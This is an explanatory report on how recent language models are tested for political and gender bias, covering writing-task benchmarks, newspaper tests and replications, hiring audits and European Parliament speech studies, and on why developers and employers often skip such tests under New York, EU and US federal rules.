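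## What have tests of recent models found, and how far can they be trusted?

Most tests of models released in 2025 and 2026 find that their political answers lean left of centre, but the size of the lean depends heavily on how the tester asks. One model gave purely left-leaning answers to the same 30 questions 80% of the time under one prompt and 34% under another. The gender results depend on the task. Recent chat models often slightly favour women when comparing job applicants, but some still tend to assume that an unidentified speaker is a man.

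### Help with writing

Röttger and colleagues ran IssueBench, their collection of realistic writing requests, on eight models in November 2024 and added DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 mini in July 2025. Even when a request named an issue without asking for a position, every model had a consistent stance, which could be neutral, on more than 70% of the 212 issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 issues, staying neutral on 69, such as the ethics of abortion, and taking a side on 111. It wrote positively about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, both of which divide US voters.

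Users could usually get the opposite view by asking for it. When asked, GPT-4o mini wrote negatively about 197 issues and positively about 167. But the models often added unrequested points for the other side, and the stronger a model's default stance, the harder it was to change.

For 20 of the issues, the researchers could compare the models with Democratic and Republican visitors to iSideWith, a US website where people vote on political questions. They scored support from −1 (everyone opposed) to 1 (everyone in favour). On average, the models' scores differed from Democrats' by 0.27 and from Republicans' by 0.77. On some issues the models went further than either party. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5. The site's visitors are volunteers, and the 20 issues are just those that appeared in both sources, so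 the exact distances could change with a different sample.

Models from different companies gave very similar responses. The main exceptions were about China, whose political system Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek V3 usually described positively.

### The developers' own scores

Anthropic tested six models on how evenly they handled mirrored political requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

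The small differences among the top scores mean little, because the Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can appreciably change the scores. Llama's low score also depended partly on the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as grader sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The published scores, including Llama's 66%, also don't show which political side got the worse answers.

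Anthropic has continued to test newer models for bias. The system cards (reports on a model's tests and safety) for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 both have sections on political even-handedness and on the BBQ stereotype questions.

OpenAI rated bias in its models on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The highest scores among its older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI's own examples of objective answers didn't score zero, so a low nonzero score may reflect strict grading. Bias appeared mainly on emotionally charged questions, and charged liberal questions affected the models more than charged conservative ones.

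OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on non-political topics, such as recipes and code. If one response in 200 were political, up to 2% of political responses could show signs of bias under the same estimate.

### One newspaper test and its replication

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put 30 political questions to six chatbots and counted how often they gave arguments from only one side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets as conservative, did so in 50%. With only 30 questions, the margin of error on 43% is about 18 points, so the order of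 Arya, Claude and Grok could easily be due to chance.

The newspaper had limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two of the models and removed these restrictions in stages:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
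| *Washington Post* result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Same instructions, without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

A 30-word answer has little room for a second view. One instruction also referred to the answer as an "essay", which may have encouraged the models to argue for one side.

The result in the last row depends on which questions are judged fair. One original question was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, with "yes" counted as the right-leaning answer. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This is a sensible way to find questions that are actually in dispute, but it means that the replication changed the questions as well as the test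 conditions.

An answer can mention both sides and still lean one way, so the replication graded the answers in the last row more strictly. By that standard, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least somewhat left, although only 10.5% were solidly left-wing. For Claude, 81.1% were even-handed and 15.8% were centre-left. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, newer models from the same two companies, did the grading, with some checks by hand. The stricter results suggest that the newspaper exaggerated how one-sided the models were but was right about the direction, at least for GPT-5.5.

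Even the direction of Grok's bias is uncertain. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions about the news. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. In the *Washington Post* test, Grok gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than one-sided right-leaning ones. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so both results could be correct.

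### Asking Democrats and Republicans

In all these tests, someone has to decide what counts as slanted. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two co-authors left that decision to more than 10,000 Americans, who judged answers from 24 models. The Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall works, reports that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, though Republicans thought it was larger. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and users trusted those answers more.

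The agreement between the parties is useful evidence, because one would expect partisan judges to disagree about the direction of any slant. However, people can perceive a slant in an accurate answer, so the survey measures perceived slant rather than whether the answers represent the evidence fairly.

### Hiring audits

An early audit using men's and women's CVs found that models preferred men, while later audits found that they preferred women.

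*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. In tests on over 500 CVs across nine occupations, the models significantly favoured men's names in 51.9% of the comparisons between groups and women's names in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest.

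In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but Black men got lower ones. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

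Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two applicants for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, the second time with the names swapped, so a better CV couldn't explain the result. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, but when they rated one CV at a time, women's advantage was negligible. Forcing a choice between two similar applicants can turn a slight preference into a visible gap. Most models also tended to pick the first applicant listed, so an audit that always listed women first would have exaggerated their advantage.

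Realistic details can also reveal bias that simpler tests miss. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) made a hiring test more realistic by adding company names, descriptions of company culture and limits on how many applicants could get an interview. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, even with instructions against discrimination that had worked in simpler tests. The gaps favoured women over men and Black applicants over white ones. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

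Job stereotypes in web text don't easily explain the preference for women, since they would favour men for jobs such as surgeon or engineer. Later training may have produced it, for instance through examples that teach models not to discriminate against women. But the audits tested finished models without comparing them to their base versions, so they can't confirm this. The change from male to female preference also coincides with a change of task, from measuring similarity with an embedding model to instructing a chat model to choose.

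A model that favors female job applicants can still show older gender stereotypes. For example, it can treat an unnamed surgeon as male and still choose the woman when a man and a woman apply for a surgeon's job.

### Gender and party in the European Parliament

*Demographics and Democracy* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) tested language models for political and gender bias using speeches from the European Parliament. Its dataset, EuroParlVote, links about 22,000 speeches in 24 languages to the speakers' votes. Five models predicted each speaker's gender from the speech, and then predicted how the speaker had voted.

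The models guessed gender correctly 60% to 65% of the time. Men gave 59% of the test speeches, so a program that always answered "male" would have done almost as well. Llama 3.2 3B nearly did that, labelling 71% of the women as men but only 18% of the men as women. GPT-4o's mistakes were much more balanced. Fine-tuning Llama on 5,000 of the speeches made it worse at recognising women, although women gave about 45% of the speeches in the training data. Men were still the larger group, and guessing the larger group improves accuracy when a speech contains few clues.

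For the voting task, the researchers told the models that every speaker was a man, and then that every speaker was a woman:

| Model | Accuracy, all "male" | Accuracy, all "female" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 77.8% | 70.6% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.6% | 63.3% | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.4% | 78.3% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% | 81.4% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 83.7% | 0.1 |

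Two other runs from the study can be used to check these gaps, one with every speaker's true gender and one with every gender reversed. Like the two runs in the table, together they include each speech once as a man's and once as a woman's, so a model with stable answers would have the same average accuracy on both pairs. Claude's averages differ by 2.2 points, so its 3.1-point gap could be mostly random variation. For Mistral and Llama, the averages differ by 1 point or less, which makes their larger gaps more convincing.

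The models generally predicted the votes of centrist and centre-left members best. GPT-4o was right about 88% of the time for liberals and for Socialists and Democrats, 86% for the far-right Identity and Democracy group, 75% for the far left and 66% for the Greens. This pattern doesn't fit a simple left-wing bias. It partly matches the perplexity results of Lerner and Yvon, whose models also did poorly on speeches by the Greens.

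A tendency to predict "for" could produce some of this pattern. About 88% of the votes in the training data were in favour, but the researchers balanced the test set between votes for and against. Identity and Democracy members gave about 6% of the training speeches but 16% of the test speeches, probably because they often voted against. Llama was noticeably better at recognising votes in favour than votes against, which would lower its accuracy for such a group whatever the group's politics. Telling the models a speaker's political group usually improved their accuracy. Gemini's, for example, rose from 76% to 87% for the European Conservatives and Reformists.

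### How wording changes the answers to questionnaires

Much of the earlier evidence for a left lean comes from questionnaires such as the political compass test. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that models gave different answers when they no longer had to pick one of the listed options. Their answers also changed with the way a choice was forced, when the statements were paraphrased, and when the models could respond at length. Results from only one version of the test may therefore reflect the effect of the prompt.

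*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron et al., 2024) found similar problems using statements from European voting advice applications. The researchers therefore asked each question in many ways and kept only the stances that stayed stable. Larger models were more consistent, and their answers generally matched the positions of left-leaning parties on the environment and welfare. However, the answers also supported law and order, a position more common on the right, and were inconsistent on migration. A single left-right score would have hidden these differences.

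In a more recent questionnaire study, *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave the political compass statements to eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek R1, and allowed only "agree" or "disagree" as answers. All eight scored as economically left and socially libertarian. On an economic scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), GPT-4.1 mini scored −0.83 in English, but its score was 0.49 further right with the Czech version. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer as a white person moved its score from −0.81 to about −0.20. Both models stayed on the left, so the direction of their lean was more reliable than its size.

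When Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, Gemini and Claude repeatedly refused to answer. Users may want a neutral assistant to refuse, but a refusal leaves the tester without a score. If the tester then uses a prompt that forces an answer, the result may describe behaviour that ordinary users never see.

Researchers have responded with tasks closer to real use, such as the writing requests in IssueBench. *Uncovering political bias in large language models* uses parliamentary motions, including 2,701 from the Netherlands and 10,584 from Norway, so that researchers can compare a model's votes with those of political parties.

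But open-ended questions don't make a test reliable by themselves. The chatbots in the *Washington Post* test wrote their own answers, yet a few instructions about length and style greatly changed the results. IssueBench is more reliable mainly because it varies the wording widely. Even so, it covers only requests for written texts in English, and a model could behave differently when someone asks it for advice on how to vote.

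### Do gender benchmarks measure the same thing?

In 2021, Blodgett and other researchers examined the sentence pairs in several stereotype benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and identified 22 kinds of flaw. Some pairs don't express a stereotype about the group they are supposed to test, and others change more than one thing at once. For example, StereoSet's gender section contrasts a "young" grandfather with an "old" one, which tests a belief about age. CrowS-Pairs swaps "women" for "house burglars" in a sentence about murder, and a model's preference between those two versions reveals little about whether it is biased against women.

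Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, checked whether the two benchmarks agree about which models are more biased. They scored versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, some of which other researchers had altered to reduce bias. An expert then corrected or removed flawed gender pairs, reducing the total from 462 to 410. Finally, the researchers balanced the kinds of stereotype in each set.

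| Version of the benchmarks | Rank correlation between their scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.325 | 0.174 |
| Flawed pairs corrected | 0.447 | 0.048 |
| Corrected and balanced | 0.667 | 0.001 |

A model's rank on the original StereoSet was a poor guide to its rank on the original CrowS-Pairs. Correcting the benchmarks' sentences made the rankings agree somewhat better, and balancing the sentences helped more. StereoSet mostly covers personality traits, such as whether men are brutes, while CrowS-Pairs mostly covers behaviour, such as who washes the dishes. A model can have one stereotype without the other, so some of the disagreement reflects a real difference in what the benchmarks measure.

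The study covers only older masked models, and even the improved benchmarks did not fully agree with each other. Its results are a reason to distrust claims such as "this model is 60% biased", or a ranking of models based on one benchmark. They cast less doubt on experiments that compare two versions of one model, such as the tests before and after researchers swapped pronouns in the training text, because both versions are tested on the same flawed sentence pairs. Those pairs can still add noise to the comparison.

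### What the answers can't show about their cause

A test of a finished model can show that its answers lean left, but not that left-leaning pretraining text caused the lean. Röttger and colleagues point out that any stage of development could contribute to it. For example, OpenAI instructed models in its published guidelines to encourage fairness and kindness, which could lead a model to support same-sex marriage even if it favors no party.

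The LessWrong post suggests other causes, including deference to expert consensus and the need to serve users in many countries. It also proposes that training against hateful language could make models wary of ordinary conservative opinions, because the two often appear together online. These explanations are plausible, but the post doesn't test them.

The similarity between models doesn't show what caused their shared lean. Companies train on much of the same web text, which could give their models the same lean, but they also have similar goals for later training, and some may train on the outputs of other companies' models. The Decoder suggests that either shared data or copied outputs could explain why Grok leans left on many topics. It sees a sign of deliberate intervention in Grok's answer on transgender rights, which was exclusively right-leaning, like Elon Musk's public position.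 The answers alone can't confirm any of these explanations.

Finding the cause of a model's bias requires access to its base model and training data. Researchers have both for open models such as OLMo, but only the developers have them for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

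## Why is stress testing often skipped?

About two-thirds of the reports that developers publish with general-purpose models describe no test for bias, and nobody knows how often the companies that fine-tune those models run one. Practitioners say they lack agreed measures, time, staff and reward. Laws have had little effect so far. New York City's audit rule has produced few audits, the European Union has postponed its main requirement until December 2027, and US federal agencies don't have to ask for test results when they buy a model.

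### How often developers report a test

Developers usually describe a model's tests in a *model card*, a short document that accompanies the model. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found that only 32,111 (43%) had a card. Of those cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation. So only about 7% of all the models had a limitations section, where a reader would expect a warning about bias. Among the 100 most prominent cards, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

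The share of cards that reported a bias test was probably much smaller. Many limitations sections dealt with other matters, such as maximum input length, and evaluation sections tended to give one average for the whole test set. These figures predate ChatGPT, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found a similar pattern, with developers often mentioning bias and safety but rarely describing them in depth.

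Large developers document more, though unevenly. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied the reports published with 186 general-purpose models up to autumn 2025. Of these reports, 125 (67%) had no bias evaluation and 121 (65%) did not compare performance across groups. The study scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test and put its results in context). The table gives the average scores for some well-known developers.

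| Developer | Models | Bias and stereotypes | Unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| Alibaba | 10 | 0 | 1.4 |
| xAI | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last column includes differences between languages, which may explain why Mistral and Alibaba score higher there than on bias.

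Reuel and colleagues also compared developers' own reports with outside evaluations. Averaged over seven kinds of social impact, the developers' reports scored 0.77 and the outside evaluations 2.64. The comparison is unfair to developers because it included outside studies only if they evaluated at least one of these impacts, but included release reports even if they evaluated none. The paper's quarterly averages imply that the 61 reports that covered bias scored about 2.1, so the main problem is missing tests rather than vague descriptions of them.

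Reporting on bias has also declined. In the same quarterly figures, the average score for bias reporting fell from 0.87 for models released in 2023 to 0.58 for those released in 2024, and changed little in the first nine months of 2025. New developers with poor documentation could account for some of the fall, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta documented its bias tests well for the first two Llama models but only mentioned them vaguely for the latest release in the study.

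The average score on a wider measure of openness, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. The index covers much more than bias, so this drop doesn't show that companies test for bias less often.

### Not reported or not done?

None of the 186 reports stated that the developer had skipped a bias evaluation, so readers can't tell whether a missing result means that the developer ran no test or kept the result private. The 67% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these models that their developers didn't test for bias. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and one from a for-profit developer said that bias gets reasonable consideration but is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The study has no separate category for political bias, so it gives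 no rate for political bias tests.

Much less is known about the people who adapt these models. Reuel and colleagues excluded models fine-tuned for a particular use, like the hypothetical CV screener. The Hugging Face figures include many fine-tuned models, but only public ones. An employer who fine-tunes a model for internal use has no reason to publish a model card.

### What gets in the way

*Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (Holstein et al., 2018) draws on interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of 267. Most interviewees said their organisations generally didn't reward work on fairness. Their teams searched for security risks in advance but often looked for bias only after a customer complained. As one engineer put it, you find out "if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams discovered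 serious problems only after releasing a product. The researchers sought out teams whose products had received press coverage about bias, so these people were probably more motivated than most.

Commercial priorities still seem to matter. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio et al., 2021), a study of 33 practitioners at three technology companies, found that business pressures put customers ahead of marginalised groups. In the 2025 interviews, a developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another interviewee said that companies worry about toxic output because it can damage their reputation, but see less reputational risk in bias. The release reports fit this account, since half covered toxic and other sensitive content but only a third covered bias.

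Practitioners also have no agreed definition of passing a stress test. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews across 23 countries, concluded that teams need to agree on definitions, measures and a formal process. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees said that there are no evaluations for bias because it depends so much on context. Public tests such as BBQ and WinoBias do exist, but neither tests a specific use such as screening CVs.

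Whether a model passes can depend on the threshold. US regulators use a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, which treats a group's selection rate as a sign of discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The invented CV screener invites 50% of men and 46% of women, a ratio of 0.92, so it would pass this rule but fail the 2-point limit. Equal results also aren't always the right standard. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) showed that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect real-world disparities.

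Missing demographic data makes some tests difficult, because an employer can't compare outcomes for real female and male applicants without knowing their gender. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) studied 116 audits of hiring tools and found that 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. But missing data is a poor reason to skip a test with counterfactual pairs, because the tester writes the applicant's gender into each invented CV.

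A stress test is often cheap to run but expensive to design. Detecting a 2-point gap in the CV example took about 1,960 pairs, or 3,920 CVs. At an assumed 1,500 tokens per CV and job description and $5 per million tokens, one run would cost about $30. The larger expense is the staff time needed to write realistic pairs, check them and interpret the results. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees described designing new evaluations as "incredibly time consuming", and another mentioned a shortage of research staff. Writing up the results takes much less effort. In Liang and colleagues' study, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 models in about 40 minutes each.

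Each additional language adds work to stress testing. Few ready-made tests cover local stereotypes outside the United States, so a developer with Turkish or Portuguese users may have to commission a new one. The team also has to know which stereotypes to look for. In Holstein and colleagues' study, a developer of image-captioning software had received complaints that it misidentified celebrities from some countries. The developer could recognise Beyoncé but not the Taiwanese celebrities whose pictures were missing, so couldn't easily fix the problem. A team that doesn't know a country's stereotypes will have the same difficulty with a language model.

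### Leaving it to someone else

A company that builds on another developer's model may assume that the developer has already checked it. No survey in this literature measures how common this assumption is, but Reuel and colleagues note that people choosing a model commonly rely on its published results instead of running their own tests. They also point out that base model developers often don't know enough about a specific use to test for it properly. Each side can therefore leave the test to the other. For example, Liang and colleagues quote a model card with a warning that the model may have the same biases as the BERT model it was built on, but the warning includes no measurement of those biases.

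Two research findings can seem to justify skipping stress testing. One is that reducing RoBERTa's pretrained gender bias barely changed the biography classifier built on it. That classifier was still biased, which is a reason to test the fine-tuned model, but a developer might conclude that pretraining bias disappears during fine-tuning and needs no further attention. The finding also doesn't apply to models adapted by prompting.

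Companies also skip stress testing because the base model, or the chat model they start from, already scored well on bias. They can't rely on that score once they have fine-tuned the model or changed its standing instructions. Some companies don't have a score at all. For example, none of the release reports for the ten Alibaba models in Reuel and colleagues' sample included a bias evaluation.

### New York's hiring audits

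New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools to have them independently audited every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. Each group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may keep using a tool with a low ratio.

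Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a human judgement. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or has ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), based on 16 interviews with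 auditors and other experts, reports that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

The law may even discourage testing. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, while a published audit could help applicants or federal regulators bring a much more expensive discrimination case, so an employer may decide that it is safer not to test. Wright and colleagues describe this incentive but couldn't measure how many employers act on it. Gerchick and colleagues, publishing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action.

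The audits that do exist are often weak evidence. Most used records of real applicants, but an audit could pool data from several employers, so the results might include few or none of the publishing employer's own applicants. Some auditors used test data instead, and in one case they generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores had no connection to the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) traces such problems to the city's rules, which leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law places no duty on the vendors who build the tools, and auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had great difficulty getting data from both vendors and employers.

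Missing data add further uncertainty. If an audit covers *n* known members of a group, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants didn't state their group, the true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants gave no gender. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 in 150 and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1.27.

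Using these limits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where every applicant with missing data belongs to the same group. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

As published, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. This is mildly reassuring about gender, but the four-fifths rule wouldn't detect a gap as small as the one in the CV example.

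### The European Union's postponed duty

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market, including hiring software, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for employment and several other areas, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. It is therefore too early to know whether the duty will lead to more or better tests.

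The same amendment lets more organisations use sensitive personal data to look for bias. The Act originally allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that a new Article 4a extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system, such as an employer. Organisations may process the data only when strictly necessary and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

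Article 4a permits organisations to use such data but doesn't require them to run a test. It applies only if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't serve the purpose. Invented CVs are synthetic data, so an employer who could find the bias with counterfactual pairs may be unable to rely on the article. The permission matters more for race and political opinions than for gender, because EU data protection law treats only the first two as sensitive.

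### Political neutrality in US federal contracts

The main US federal rule concerns political bias. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to carry out the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing. Under the order, neutral models "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

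A company that pretrains a model on left-leaning web pages, and never tries to make it lean left, has arguably not "intentionally" encoded a partisan judgement. But the model may still fail the broader requirement to be neutral. The guidance doesn't settle whether such a model complies, or specify how large a lean an agency should accept.

It also doesn't require a bias test. Agencies must ask every seller for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, user guidance, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the methods and results of the seller's bias tests, and Vought gives paired prompts on political topics as an example. Sellers who didn't develop the model may have little of this information. The contract requirements don't apply to models acquired under a free, open-source licence, though agencies should still check these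 models before use.

Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in a letter, so the requirements have reached at least one agency's contracts. The letter doesn't show whether sellers now test more often.

### The case against mandatory tests

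A legal duty to test would cost small developers more in proportion to their size. A large company can spread the cost of one evaluation over millions of users, while a five-person firm that fine-tunes a model for Portuguese CVs might need to commission a Portuguese test for a handful of clients. Reuel and colleagues favour stronger reporting rules but warn that, without support, these could burden small developers and organisations in the Global South the most. They propose standard templates and shared public infrastructure. Lawmakers could also limit the duty to uses such as hiring, where a biased model can keep people from getting jobs.

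Another objection is that companies would do the minimum. New York's experience supports this, since an audit based on random numbers costs money without protecting anyone. One auditor there passed tools even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had reported a failure. A law could prevent the worst of this by specifying which data are acceptable and requiring auditors to file their reports in a public register. Even then, companies might tune their models to the official test and ignore other biases.

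Organisations would also still fear lawsuits. Reuel and colleagues suggest *safe harbours*, which protect organisations that report problems in good faith. This would weaken the incentive to avoid looking for problems, but it could also shield an employer who found a bias and did nothing. Making the protection depend on fixing the problem would reduce that risk.

Political tests raise a harder problem because someone has to define neutrality. Testers already decide which questions have more than one legitimate answer, and a mandatory test would give that decision to a government with political interests. The title of the US order mentions only "woke" AI, so a company that depends on federal contracts might reasonably worry more about a left lean than a right one. A later administration could use the same contract terms to discourage a right lean instead. Requiring companies to publish their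 prompts, grading rules and results would avoid an official definition of neutrality, and readers who disagreed with a company's choices could check them.

The argument for a legal duty to test is strongest where outsiders can't run the test themselves. Anyone with access to a public chatbot can send it the same political request with the sides swapped, as academics and journalists already do. But an applicant rejected by an employer's private CV screener can't find out what the tool would have done with the same CV under a different name.
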